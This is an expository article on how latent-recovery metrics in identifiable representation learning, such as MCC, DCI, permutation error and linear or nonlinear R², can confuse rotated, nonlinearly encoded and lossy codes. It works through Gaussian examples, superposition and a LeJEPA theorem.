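# Interpreting a low latent-recovery score: rotation, nonlinear encoding or missing information

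## What recovery scores measure and why a low one is ambiguous

Representation learning trains a model to turn raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a shorter list of numbers that other programs can use. Researchers often want those numbers to match the real variables behind the data, such as an object's position, size and lighting. A method is called identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers those variables, except for some harmless ambiguity such as their order. Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) and causal representation learning have produced many proofs of this kind. To check a proof in practice, or to examine a network that no proof covers, researchers generate data from known variables and score how closely the network's numbers match them.

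When a recovery score is low, the network may have dropped a variable, kept every variable but spread each one over several numbers, or stored a variable in a single number on a nonlinear scale. The most common score can be identical in all three cases, even though the remedies differ. A dropped variable usually means training the network again, while a variable spread over several numbers needs only a change of axes after training.

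### Latents, observations and codes

The latents z = (z₁, …, z_d) are the true variables that generated the data. A generator g turns them into an observation x = g(z), as a renderer turns positions and lighting into an image. The encoder f, which is the trained network, turns the observation into a code f(x), a vector of m numbers called coordinates. Recovery depends only on the composed map h = f∘g, which takes the latents to the code. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) calls h the recovery map, and recovery scores all measure its shape.

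The same set-up applies to language models, although they have no renderer. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) treat a text as the product of underlying concepts c. They assume that the model's activations, f(g(c)), are linear in those concepts, so that f(g(c)) = Ac. They note that A cannot be invertible on all the concepts at once, because they expect far more concepts than an activation vector has entries. A can therefore lose information even though it is linear. To address this, they study differences between paired texts, so that only the concepts that vary within pairs matter.

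### Classes of recovery

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) sorts encoders by the form of h and illustrates the classes with an electrical circuit whose latents are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

The strictest class is recovery up to permutation and scale, where h(z) = PDz, P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. The code (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) qualifies. Differences in order, sign and units don't count as errors, because the data don't determine them.

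Recovery up to elementwise nonlinear maps is a looser standard. Each coordinate still depends on only one latent, but it can be any smooth invertible function of that latent, as in the code (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V).

Linear recovery loosens the definition differently. It allows h(z) = Az + b with A invertible, so each coordinate may mix all four quantities. A rotation is the special case in which A is orthogonal, so it turns or reflects the space without stretching it. Neither of the two looser classes contains the other, since cubing each latent is elementwise but not linear, and a 30-degree rotation is linear but not elementwise. The maps that belong to both classes are those that permute and scale the latents, with or without a shift.

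The condition number of A, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, measures how unevenly a linear code stretches the latents, not how badly it mixes them. Every rotation has condition number 1, including the 45-degree rotation that mixes two latents in equal parts. Joshi and colleagues use the condition number to measure mixing, and they incorrectly write that a value of 1 brings the code back to the one-to-one case.

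Whether mixing matters when no information is lost depends on what the code is for. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one coordinate mixes the cup's position with the knife's, changing that coordinate moves both. A program can undo the mixture if it reads the whole code, but not if it acts through a single coordinate.

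Theory also gives a reason to expect mixtures. In contrastive learning, training pulls together the codes of related observations and pushes unrelated ones apart. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that, for latents spread uniformly over a convex region, the best possible encoder recovers them up to permutation, sign and scale, provided that the closeness of related observations follows an L^α distance with α at least 1 and different from 2. When α is 2, the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, which stays the same when the space is rotated, so training does not favor one set of axes over another. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) calls recovery up to a linear mixture "weak" identifiability and recovery up to permutation "strong" identifiability, and reports that the strong kind is provably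 impossible in the corresponding Gaussian case. Theory can therefore predict a poor one-to-one match even for a perfectly trained network.

### Scores that look for one coordinate per latent

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the standard one-to-one score. The experimenter takes a sample with both latents and codes and computes the absolute correlation between every latent and every coordinate, which gives a table with d rows and m columns. A matching algorithm then assigns each latent its own coordinate to maximize the total, and the MCC is the average over the assigned pairs. It equals 1 only if every latent is a straight-line function of its assigned coordinate.

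Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. They found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on linear R² and two on DCI (both defined below). MCC, the most common score at about 40 percent of the papers, targets the strictest class of recovery.

Papers compute MCC in different ways. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) picks the best coordinate for each latent separately and lets two latents share one. Suppose a code has one coordinate equal to (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and another that is pure noise, with z₁ and z₂ independent and of equal variance. Both latents correlate at 0.71 with the first coordinate, so the score is 0.71 if they can share it. With one-to-one matching, one latent must be matched to the noise coordinate, and the score is 0.35. Another variant replaces ordinary correlation with rank correlation, which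 is 1 for any strictly increasing function, so encoding a latent on a nonlinear but increasing scale doesn't lower the score.

Permutation error starts from the map instead of the correlations. The experimenter fits a matrix from latents to coordinates and asks how far it is from a scaled permutation. Usage varies here too, and more than with MCC. A common choice is the Amari index, which *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) defines for a d × d matrix with entries p_ij as

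E(P) = (1/2d) Σ_i ( Σ_j |p_ij| / max_k |p_ik| − 1 ) + (1/2d) Σ_j ( Σ_i |p_ij| / max_k |p_kj| − 1 ).

The formula divides each row by its largest entry, sums the row and subtracts 1, so a row with a single nonzero entry contributes nothing. It then does the same for columns. With this normalisation, the index runs from 0 to d − 1. *Supervised Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Multi-Trial Source Separation* (2025) notes that the closely related Amari distance is zero exactly when the matrix is a scaled permutation, and that computing it requires the true mixing matrix, so it can only be used in simulations. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) extends the idea to nonlinear maps by comparing their matrices of partial derivatives, and reports the result alongside MCC.

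Other papers measure different quantities under similar names. Zheng and colleagues use the distance from the fitted rotation to the nearest signed permutation. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) estimates which coordinate belongs to which concept and defines "permutation error" as the share of concepts assigned to the wrong coordinate. This error can be zero for a badly mixed code, as long as the largest component of each mixture is the right one. A permutation is also not always harmless, because in some models the order of the latents encodes which can cause which. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model, so it reports errors both with and without first aligning the order. Below, permutation error means the Amari index of the best linear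 fit from latents to coordinates.

The DCI scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, come from predictors. For each latent j the experimenter trains a model to predict it from the code, and reads off how important each coordinate i was. Call that importance R_ij. Mueller and colleagues write the first two scores as

D_i = 1 + Σ_j R_ij log R_ij and C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log R_ij.

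Both sums are negative entropies. D_i is near 1 when coordinate i helps to predict a single latent, and C_j is near 1 when only one coordinate helps to predict latent j. Both scores run from 0 to 1 only if the importances in each sum add up to 1 and the base of the logarithm is the number of terms in that sum. Informativeness, I, is 1 minus the prediction error. One paper may use a linear predictor and another a set of decision trees, so I can be a linear or a nonlinear score, and two papers' values may not be comparable.

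Mueller and colleagues add explicitness, E, which is high if simple predictors already do well. I = E = 1 indicates linear recovery, D = C = I = 1 indicates recovery up to elementwise maps, and all four scores at 1 indicate recovery up to sign and permutation. They used these scores to find out why their own MCCs were low. Their codes came from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. The concepts were properties of sentences, such as tense and sentiment. D, I and E were high and C was low. The codes contained the concepts, and most features tracked only one concept, but a probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy on a concept levelled off. The MCC was therefore low because each concept was split across several features, with little or no information missing.

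### Scores that use the whole code

A linear probe predicts a latent as a weighted sum of all the code's coordinates plus a constant. The experimenter fits the weights on one part of the data and reports R² on the rest, which is 1 minus the squared prediction error divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the mean. For any invertible matrix A, a probe on Ac can make exactly the same predictions as a probe on the code c by using different weights. This makes linear R² the natural score for linear recovery, but it also means that the score cannot distinguish a rotated code from one that matches the latents one to one.

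A nonlinear decoder makes the same prediction with a more flexible model, such as a small neural network or kernel regression. It can also undo nonlinear rescaling and mixing that no weighted sum can undo.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) approaches recovery from the side of the network's output. Take a network that adds two digits, and run it on 3 + 4 and on 5 + 1. Copy the part of the internal state that supposedly holds the first digit from the second run into the first, and let the computation finish. If the supposition is right, the answer becomes 5 + 4 = 9. IIA is the share of such swaps after which the output changes as swapping the latent itself would have changed it. A probe shows that information is present, while IIA bears on whether the network uses it in that place, so the two can disagree. A low IIA is ambiguous in much the same way as a low MCC, since swapping one coordinate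 of a rotated code carries over a piece of several latents. (The "intervention error" in Garg and colleagues is unrelated. It counts wrong guesses about which latents an intervention changed.)

An invertible map loses no information because its inverse is a decoder. If c = h(z) and h is invertible, then z = h⁻¹(c), so two inputs with different latents never share a code, however complicated h is. In practice, a latent that the encoder shrinks by a factor of a billion disappears in rounding error, but the rotations and nonlinear rescalings considered here don't shrink latents nearly that much.

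The converse inference, from a decoder's result back to the code, works in one direction only. A decoder has no input except the code, so whatever accuracy it reaches on fresh data, the code must have contained at least that much information about the latent. Failure has no such implication. The decoder may have been too simple, or the training data too few. For a given latent z_j the highest R² that any decoder can reach is 1 − E[Var(z_j | c)] / Var(z_j), the share of the latent's variance that the code removes, and a trained decoder approaches this ceiling from below. (How powerful a decoder can be before its success stops meaning much about the network is a separate problem.)

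Even the ceiling on R² can understate how much information the code holds about a latent. Suppose a coordinate holds z², where z is a standard Gaussian. Since z and −z are equally likely given the code, the best guess for z is always 0, and no decoder can achieve an R² above 0. Yet a decoder trained to predict |z| could do so perfectly, because the code has lost only the sign of z.

### Three encoders with the same MCC

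The following encoders are invented for illustration, and their scores follow from the moments of the Gaussian distribution. The two latents, z₁ and z₂, are independent standard Gaussians.

The rotating encoder turns the pair by 39.2 degrees. Its coordinates are c₁ = 0.775z₁ − 0.632z₂ and c₂ = 0.632z₁ + 0.775z₂, where 0.775 and 0.632 are the cosine and sine of the angle. Each latent has an absolute correlation of 0.775 with one coordinate and 0.632 with the other. The best matching pairs each latent with the coordinate it correlates with more strongly, so the MCC is 0.775. Reversing the rotation recovers both latents exactly (for instance, z₁ = 0.775c₁ + 0.632c₂), so linear R² is 1 for both.

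The cubing encoder outputs z₁³ and z₂³. For a standard Gaussian, the mean of z⁴ is 3 and the mean of z⁶ is 15, so the correlation between z and z³ is 3/√15 = 0.775, which is also the MCC. The other coordinate is independent and doesn't help a linear probe, so the probe's R² for each latent is the squared correlation, 9/15 = 0.6. A decoder that takes cube roots recovers both latents exactly.

The lossy encoder outputs z₁ unchanged, but its second coordinate is 0.549z₂ + 0.836ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise independent of both latents. The correlations are 1 and 0.549, which again average 0.775. Linear R² is 1 for z₁ and 0.549² = 0.30 for z₂. A nonlinear decoder can't improve on this, because the best predictor for jointly Gaussian variables is linear.

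| Encoder | MCC | Permutation error | Linear R² (z₁, z₂) | Best nonlinear R² (z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating | 0.775 | 0.82 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cubing | 0.775 | 0 | 0.60, 0.60 | 1, 1 |
| Lossy | 0.775 | 0 | 1, 0.30 | 1, 0.30 |

Permutation error distinguishes the rotating encoder from the other two, whose fitted matrices are diagonal. So do D and C, which are 1 for the cubing and lossy encoders and close to 0 for the rotating one (0.01 if importance is the size of a probe's weight, 0.03 if it is the square of the weight). The rank-correlation version of MCC instead distinguishes the cubing encoder, with a score of 1 compared with 0.76 for the rotating encoder and 0.77 for the lossy one.

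When the matched correlations are reported separately instead of averaged, the lossy encoder has 1 and 0.549, while the other two encoders have 0.775 for both latents. This difference appears only because all the noise is in one coordinate. If the noise were spread so that both latents had a correlation of 0.775, the lossy encoder would have the same matched correlations as the other two, with an R² of 0.6 for both latents from any decoder.

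Rotating a code also changes what happens when someone intervenes on it. To set z₁ to 1 for an input with latents (0, 0), someone might copy in the first code coordinate from an input with latents (1, 0). The new code is (0.775, 0), which corresponds to latents of 0.60 and −0.49. The swap therefore moves z₁ only part of the way to 1 and also changes z₂, which should have stayed at 0.

With only two latents, a rotation can't push MCC below 0.71, but with more latents it can push the score lower. For example, a rotation can mix sixteen independent latents so evenly that every correlation is 0.25. The MCC is then 0.25, even though a linear probe can recover every latent from the code.

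### Comparing the scores on one code

For any single latent the scores come in a fixed order. One coordinate is a special case of a weighted sum, and a weighted sum is a special case of a general decoder, so

(matched correlation)² ≤ linear R² ≤ best nonlinear R² ≤ 1.

Each gap in this chain has its own cause. The gap between the squared correlation and linear R² is the variance the probe recovers by combining coordinates, and a large one points to a rotation or some other linear mixture. The gap between linear and nonlinear R² is the variance that only a nonlinear probe can recover. The gap between nonlinear R² and 1 is the variance that no decoder has recovered. For either latent in the rotating encoder, the squared correlation, linear R² and nonlinear R² are 0.60, 1 and 1. They are 0.60, 0.60 and 1 for the cubing encoder, and all three are 0.30 for z₂ in the lossy encoder.

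The comparison only works if all three scores are computed on the same representation and the same held-out samples. Zheng and colleagues do this for the first step, reporting linear R² and MCC on one representation, so a high R² with a low MCC can only mean mixing. The scores also need a null baseline, the value an uninformative representation would get, because MCC in particular can be well above zero by chance.

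Scores are harder to interpret when an encoder combines rotation with a nonlinear transformation. An encoder that rotates the two latents by 39.2 degrees and then cubes the results has matched correlations of 0.60, linear R² of 0.60 and nonlinear R² of 1. The squared correlation is 0.36, so there is a gap both between it and linear R² and between linear and nonlinear R². Because the cubing follows the rotation, a linear probe cannot undo the rotation until the cubing is undone. A large gap between linear and nonlinear R² therefore shows that the readout must be nonlinear, but not that each latent has its own coordinate.

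The cause of the last gap is the least certain, because either a weak decoder or a missing latent can produce it. In the Gaussian example, we can calculate which one is responsible. We usually can't do this for a trained network, so the experimenter has to try stronger decoders or look for inputs that differ in the latent but receive the same code.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues trained contrastive encoders on latents drawn from the surface of a sphere, with five different generators. When paired observations could differ in every latent, linear R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. When the first latent was always the same within a pair, linear R² dropped to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the generators and to 0.72 for the fifth, with large differences between runs. These results support their conclusion that the encoders no longer preserve the geometry of the latents. But neither linear R² nor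 the paper's two other scores, MCC and an error in angles, can show whether the encoders lost information about the latents or encoded it nonlinearly. Their theorem doesn't show this either. It proves that a distorted map achieves a lower training loss than any rotation, but the map in the proof only shrinks the varying latents slightly and rescales the result back onto the sphere. That map is invertible and would barely lower linear R², whereas the trained encoders lowered it substantially. Finding out whether they kept the information would require a nonlinear decoder trained on the same codes.

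## Artificial encoders whose contents are known

When a trained network gets a low recovery score, it is often unclear whether the network or the score is at fault. Joshi and colleagues, in work presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, replaced the network with formulas they chose. They drew latents at random, used the formulas to turn them into codes, and scored the codes. Because they knew what every code contained, a misleading score could only come from the metric or how they applied it.

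Most of their results use 1,000 samples of five latents and average over five random seeds. When a score needed a trained predictor, they fitted it on 80 percent of the samples and tested it on the rest. They used latents that were independent, correlated or linked by an exact formula. In their circuit example, temperature alone determines resistance, while current and resistance together determine voltage (V = IR).

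| Encoder | What the coordinates hold | What the code keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | One latent each, rescaled or passed through an invertible curve | Everything |
| Linearly mixed | Weighted sums of all the latents | Everything |
| Undercomplete | Some latents, rescaled; the rest are absent | The latents present, and anything they determine |
| Overcomplete | More coordinates than latents: copies or mixtures | Everything |
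| Distributed | Several coordinates per latent, none sufficient alone | Everything |
| Random | Noise unrelated to the latents | Nothing |

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test discrete latents or encoders with random noise, and that trained encoders need a separate study. Their experiments therefore show that a score can mislead, but not how often it does so in practice. Without noise, each of their codes either keeps a latent or omits it entirely, so the table includes no case of partial loss like the noisy coordinate of the lossy encoder above.

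### Low scores for codes that lose nothing

Suppose a latent is an angle between −π and π, and the code stores its sine and its cosine. The angle can be recovered only from both coordinates together. If all angles are equally likely, the angle has a correlation of √6/π = 0.78 with its sine and 0 with its cosine, so the MCC is 0.78. Using rank correlation doesn't solve the problem, because the sine both rises and falls over the range. The cosine doesn't improve a linear probe, which has an R² of 0.61, while a decoder that computes the angle from both coordinates has an R² of 1. The three scores follow the same pattern as those for the cubing encoder.

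Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of about 0.85 for codes of this kind, though the value depends on how the latents are distributed and would be 0.92 for a standard Gaussian latent. With ten coordinates per latent, the MCC fell to about 0.65. For more than two coordinates per latent, however, they replaced the sines and cosines with a code that divides the latent's range into intervals and gives each interval its own coordinate, with only one coordinate active at a time. A coordinate that is inactive over most of the range doesn't vary with the latent there, so the best single match gets worse as the number of intervals grows. The latent is fully recoverable only if the active coordinate also encodes the latent's position within the interval. The disentanglement score, D, stayed near 1 for all of these codes because each coordinate helps to predict only one latent.

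D has the opposite weakness. It was close to zero for linearly mixed codes of correlated latents, which Joshi and colleagues count as a false negative because a linear map recovers every latent. That seems too harsh, since D measures whether each coordinate concerns a single latent, and in these codes none does. The rotating encoder above also has a D close to zero, even though its latents are independent. The real problem is that an uninformative code can have a D near zero too, so D can't distinguish a rotation from missing information, whereas linear R² can.

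An exact link between latents can lower D even for a perfect code. When z₂ = z₁³ and each latent has its own coordinate, a flexible predictor can use either coordinate for either latent. It may divide the importance between them, which makes both coordinates look mixed. A linear predictor does not have this problem, because each latent is an exact multiple of its own coordinate and the other coordinate gets no weight. (Joshi and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but from the incorrect premise that z and z³ are uncorrelated for a Gaussian. Their correlation is 0.775, as in the cubing encoder.)

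Dependence between latents matters more when the code omits one of them. In an experiment with ten latents, one was the cube of another. A code that omitted the cube lost no information, and R² and D rightly stayed near 1. In another version, the omitted latent depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance. The code again lost no information, but the scores fell just as they did when the code omitted an independent latent.

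If a latent is the product of two independent latents with mean zero, its correlation with each of them is zero. No linear probe can then recover any of it from those two, so the linear R² is zero, yet a decoder that multiplies them recovers it exactly. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects this kind of redundancy, but their result concerns only the predictors they trained, and as described earlier, a decoder's failure doesn't show that the information is missing. They also describe the predictor behind R² as linear in one place and nonlinear in another.

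### High scores for codes that are mixed or incomplete

A score that isn't low can be just as uninformative. Joshi and colleagues removed latents from a code one by one until only one of ten was left, and MCC stayed at 1.0 throughout. The cause is simple: MCC averages over matched pairs, and a code with one coordinate has only one pair. Dividing by the number of latents instead would give 0.1, which is also the average R² when the latents are independent. (When they are correlated, R² is higher, because a probe can partly guess an absent latent from the others.)

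Joshi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, D also tends to 1 in this experiment, because no coordinate is important for predicting an absent latent, so that latent drops out of the average. But in their measurements, D declined steadily as they removed latents. The way they computed importance may explain the difference. Tree-based predictors often rescale each latent's importances to sum to 1, even for a latent they can't predict. An absent latent would then add noise to the average instead of dropping out.

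Correlated latents can raise the MCC of a mixed code. Take two latents of equal variance with correlation ρ, and the coordinates c₁ = z₁ + εz₂ and c₂ = εz₁ + z₂, where ε is between 0 and 1. Each matched correlation is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, this correlation is 0.89 for uncorrelated latents and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, although the encoder is the same. As ρ approaches 1, the two latents become almost the same variable, so a sum of them correlates almost perfectly with either. In the experiments, the MCC of mixed codes reached 0.97. Linear R² is 1 whatever the correlation between the latents, so when they are highly correlated, high values of both scores don't rule out mixing.

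Whether the MCC of a linear mixture approaches 1 as the latents become more correlated depends on the weights, although Joshi and colleagues state this limit as a general result. A 45-degree rotation is a counterexample. One of its coordinates is proportional to z₁ − z₂, and that coordinate's correlation with each latent shrinks to 0 as the latents become more alike, so MCC falls from 0.71 toward 0.5. For the rotating encoder, whose angle is 39.2 degrees, MCC does approach 1, but slowly: it is 0.775 for uncorrelated latents, 0.79 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.93 at ρ = 0.99. High correlation between latents therefore makes MCC unreliable, and the score can be too high or too low.

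Extra coordinates can also raise D. For linear mixtures of five latents, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per latent to about 0.80 with ten, although the coordinates were still mixtures.

### The score of pure noise

MCC is above zero even for a code that has nothing to do with the latents, because the matching picks out the largest chance correlations. The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Over n samples, the correlation between a latent and an unrelated coordinate is roughly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that its absolute value exceeds t is about exp(−nt²/2), leaving aside factors that change more slowly. With m coordinates to choose from, the expected number above t is about m·exp(−nt²/2), which equals 1 when

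t = √(2 log m / n).

Each latent's best-match correlation is therefore about this value. If there are many more coordinates than latents, two latents seldom have the same best match, so the average over all latents, called the null floor of MCC, is about the same. For five coordinates and 1,000 samples, the formula gives 0.06, so chance matches barely affect the results above.

The floor is much higher with few samples. Joshi and colleagues compare the formula with scores they measured for random codes that have as many coordinates as latents. They list only the ratio m/n, but their values for the formula correspond to m = 10, which gives the sample sizes below.

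| m/n | Samples if m = 10 | Formula | Measured MCC of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

At m/n = 0.5, noise scored 0.83, far above the formula's 0.48. Joshi and colleagues say this is because the approximation is loose for small m and sample correlations have heavy tails for small n, but neither explains the gap. For Gaussian noise with ten coordinates and 20 samples, the exact distribution gives an average best match of about 0.42, which is below the formula's value, and forcing the latents to take different coordinates can only lower it. The tails also aren't heavy, since a correlation can't exceed 1.

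So 20 samples should not produce an average anywhere near 0.83. Four samples would, because matching ten latents to ten noise coordinates then gives an average of about 0.85. Joshi and colleagues held out a fifth of their samples to test their predictors, which is four out of 20. They may have computed MCC on those four alone, but this is only a guess.

Small samples inflate MCC, whatever the exact figures. But the formula from Joshi and colleagues depends strongly on n and only weakly on m, so it doesn't support their rule of distrusting MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1. The formula gives 0.18 for a language model with 4,096 coordinates and 500 samples, where m/n is above 8, but 0.48 for ten coordinates and 20 samples, where m/n is only 0.5.

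Measuring the floor directly is safer. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random code with the same number of samples, coordinates and latents. Another option is to keep the real code and shuffle which input each code vector belongs to. Shuffling destroys any relation to the latents but preserves the correlations among the coordinates, which a random code lacks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffling to correct scores that compare two networks, setting the zero point from the shuffled scores and leaving the maximum unchanged.

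Linear R² on held-out data hardly needs this correction. For random codes, it was close to zero at every size Joshi and colleagues tried, because weights fitted to chance patterns don't predict new samples. However, it can need more data to stabilize, about 500 samples for nonlinear codes, whereas MCC was usually stable with 100.

### More latents than coordinates

A network can store more latents than it has coordinates if only a few latents are active (nonzero) for any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this, which is called superposition, in small networks. For example, a network can store three latents in a plane, along directions 120 degrees apart, if only one is active at a time and its value is always positive. The code's direction identifies the active latent and its length gives the value, so no information is missing. But no linear probe can read the first latent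 correctly, because the probe would have to give 0 along the other two directions, and a linear function that is 0 along two different directions in a plane is 0 everywhere.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how superposition affects one-to-one scores. In one of their comparisons between two networks, each coordinate of the first network holds a single latent, so the comparison is effectively between latents and a code. If each coordinate of the second network mixes n uncorrelated latents in equal parts, the matched correlations are 1/√n, or 0.58 for three latents. An ordinary rotation can lower the score by the same factor, as in the earlier example with sixteen latents, but a change of axes can undo the rotation, which it can't do for superposition.

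Sparse recovery can undo superposition by searching for a small set of active latents that would produce the observed code. Longon and colleagues prove that exact sparse recovery brings the one-to-one score to 1 if the mixing nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Before this recovery, the score understates how much the two networks have in common.

Longon and colleagues tested this on pairs of small networks that compressed 64 sparse latents into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and used sparse autoencoders to recover the latents. Replacing the neurons with the autoencoders' features raised the one-to-one score considerably for 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for 8, possibly because the two 8-neuron networks had kept few latents in common. On networks trained to classify photographs, the score rose at both layers tested in a vision transformer. In a ResNet-50, an older type of image network,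 it rose at the deeper layer and fell at the earlier one. Nobody knows the true latents of these image networks, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have constructed new features instead of separating existing ones.

A linear probe can recover latents from a rotated code that a one-to-one score misses, but it can fail under superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the code is a weighted sum of latent directions, from linear accessibility, where linear probes can read the latents back. If at most k of d latents are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them all from on the order of k log(d/k) coordinates. Linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k) coordinates to stay within a fixed error for every possible combination of latents.

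The factor of k² comes from interference. A probe for one latent also picks up a little of every other active latent. To keep k such contributions below a total error of ε, each must be below about ε/k, and the number of coordinates required grows with the square of k/ε. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 100 of a million latents are active. With the unknown constants in the formulas set to 1, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 coordinates and linear recovery about 20,000, compared with the 4,096 in a typical language model.

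These figures describe the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for a fixed set of active latents with randomly chosen directions, order k log d coordinates are enough for linear reading with high probability. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, obtain a similar scaling for identifying randomly chosen active latents with a linear readout followed by a threshold. The constants still matter. For the same million latents with 100 active, an error below 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's condition is met with about 15,300 coordinates, even without noise. Fewer coordinates may be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

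Linear probes can have very low R² even when they can tell which latents are active. If the latents are uncorrelated and the code is linear, the R² values of the best linear probes add up to at most m, the number of coordinates, because they are the diagonal entries of a projection matrix of rank at most m. The average R² over d latents is therefore at most m/d, which is 0.47 for 100 latents in 47 coordinates. A code that kept 47 independent latents and omitted the other 53 would average exactly 0.47, so average linear R² can't distinguish superposition from missing information, even with unlimited data.

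Barin-Pacela and colleagues built codes of this kind, with ten latents active at a time, and trained linear probes to predict the true latents. At 10,000 latents, the MCC between the probes' predictions and the latents was only 0.07. The predictions for one latent still separated inputs where it exceeded 0.5 from the others with an AUC of about 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen input where the latent exceeds 0.5 ranks above a randomly chosen input where it doesn't.) Success on one latent is therefore weak evidence about the rest. Superposition may not be the only cause of the low MCC, since a typical latent was active in only about five of the 5,000 training samples.

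The probes also performed poorly on new combinations of latents. The latent to be predicted was active only alongside latents from one half of the list during training, but alongside latents from the other half in the test. A probe can do well in training by relying on the latents that usually accompany the target, but this stops working when those latents change. With 100 latents and at least 1,000 training samples, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.68 on the new combinations, compared with 0.88 for a sparse-recovery method that had to learn the latent directions itself.

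When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions, the results were much better. For each code c, they looked for the latents z that minimize

½‖c − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of W are the latent directions and λ sets how strongly the method favors having few active latents. On familiar combinations, the MCC was at least 0.95 at every size up to 10,000 latents. The codes therefore still contained the latents that the linear probes had failed to read.

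For a trained network, the experimenter has to estimate W. At 10,000 latents, the method that learned W from the codes had an MCC of about 0.3. Sparse autoencoders also mostly did poorly, and running the search with their learned directions barely helped because many of those directions were wrong. A low score after sparse recovery can therefore result from wrong directions, even when the code contains every latent.

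## A self-supervised model that recovers the latents up to a rotation

Under idealized conditions, a theorem determines LeJEPA's code almost completely, whereas for most trained networks nobody knows in advance what the code should look like. LeJEPA is self-supervised, meaning that it trains an encoder without labels. Its first goal, alignment, is to give similar codes to two related observations, such as neighboring video frames. Alignment alone would favor an encoder that outputs the same code for everything, so a second term, SIGReg, pushes the codes toward a standard Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated coordinates. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove the theorem in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, showing that if the latents are also Gaussian, the best possible code is a rotation of them.

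### Why the best code is a rotation

The theorem concerns d independent latents, each standard Gaussian. The second view has latents

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation of each latent with itself across the two views. As before, h is the map from latents to code. Training minimizes L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² among maps whose output is standard Gaussian. The theorem states that L(h) is at least 2(1 − ρ)d, and that it equals this value only if h(z) = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q. The generator can be highly nonlinear, as long as the encoder is flexible enough to undo it.

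Every code coordinate has variance 1, so expanding the square gives L(h) = 2d − 2 Σ_i E[h_i(z′) h_i(z)]. Minimizing the loss therefore means making each coordinate correlate as strongly as possible across the two views. The proof splits each coordinate into Hermite polynomials, which do for Gaussian variables roughly what sine waves do for sound. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They are uncorrelated with one another, and any function of z with finite variance is a weighted sum of such polynomials plus a constant. (With several latents, the building blocks are products of these polynomials, and their degrees add up.)

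A Hermite polynomial of degree k has correlation ρ^k across the views. For degree 2, the expected value of z′² − 1 given z is ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1, which equals ρ²(z² − 1). Polynomials of different degrees don't correlate across views, so a coordinate with a share w_k of its variance at degree k has correlation

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1, and ρ² and all higher powers are smaller than ρ, so the sum is at most ρ. It equals ρ only if w₁ = 1, which makes the coordinate linear in the latents. Since the coordinates are also uncorrelated with unit variance, the matrix Q must be orthogonal.

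The cubing encoder from the earlier example shows how large the penalty is. Since z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z, 60 percent of its variance is at degree 1 and 40 percent at degree 3. With ρ = 0.95, its correlation across views is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.857 = 0.913. The rotating encoder reaches 0.95, and so does an encoder that gives each latent its own coordinate. Training thus penalizes the nonlinear code but has no preference between the rotated code and the exact one. (Cubed latents aren't Gaussian, but the proof only needs uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance.)

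Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among independent latents that change through additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee a linear code. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a latent across views still increases with the latent but is curved.

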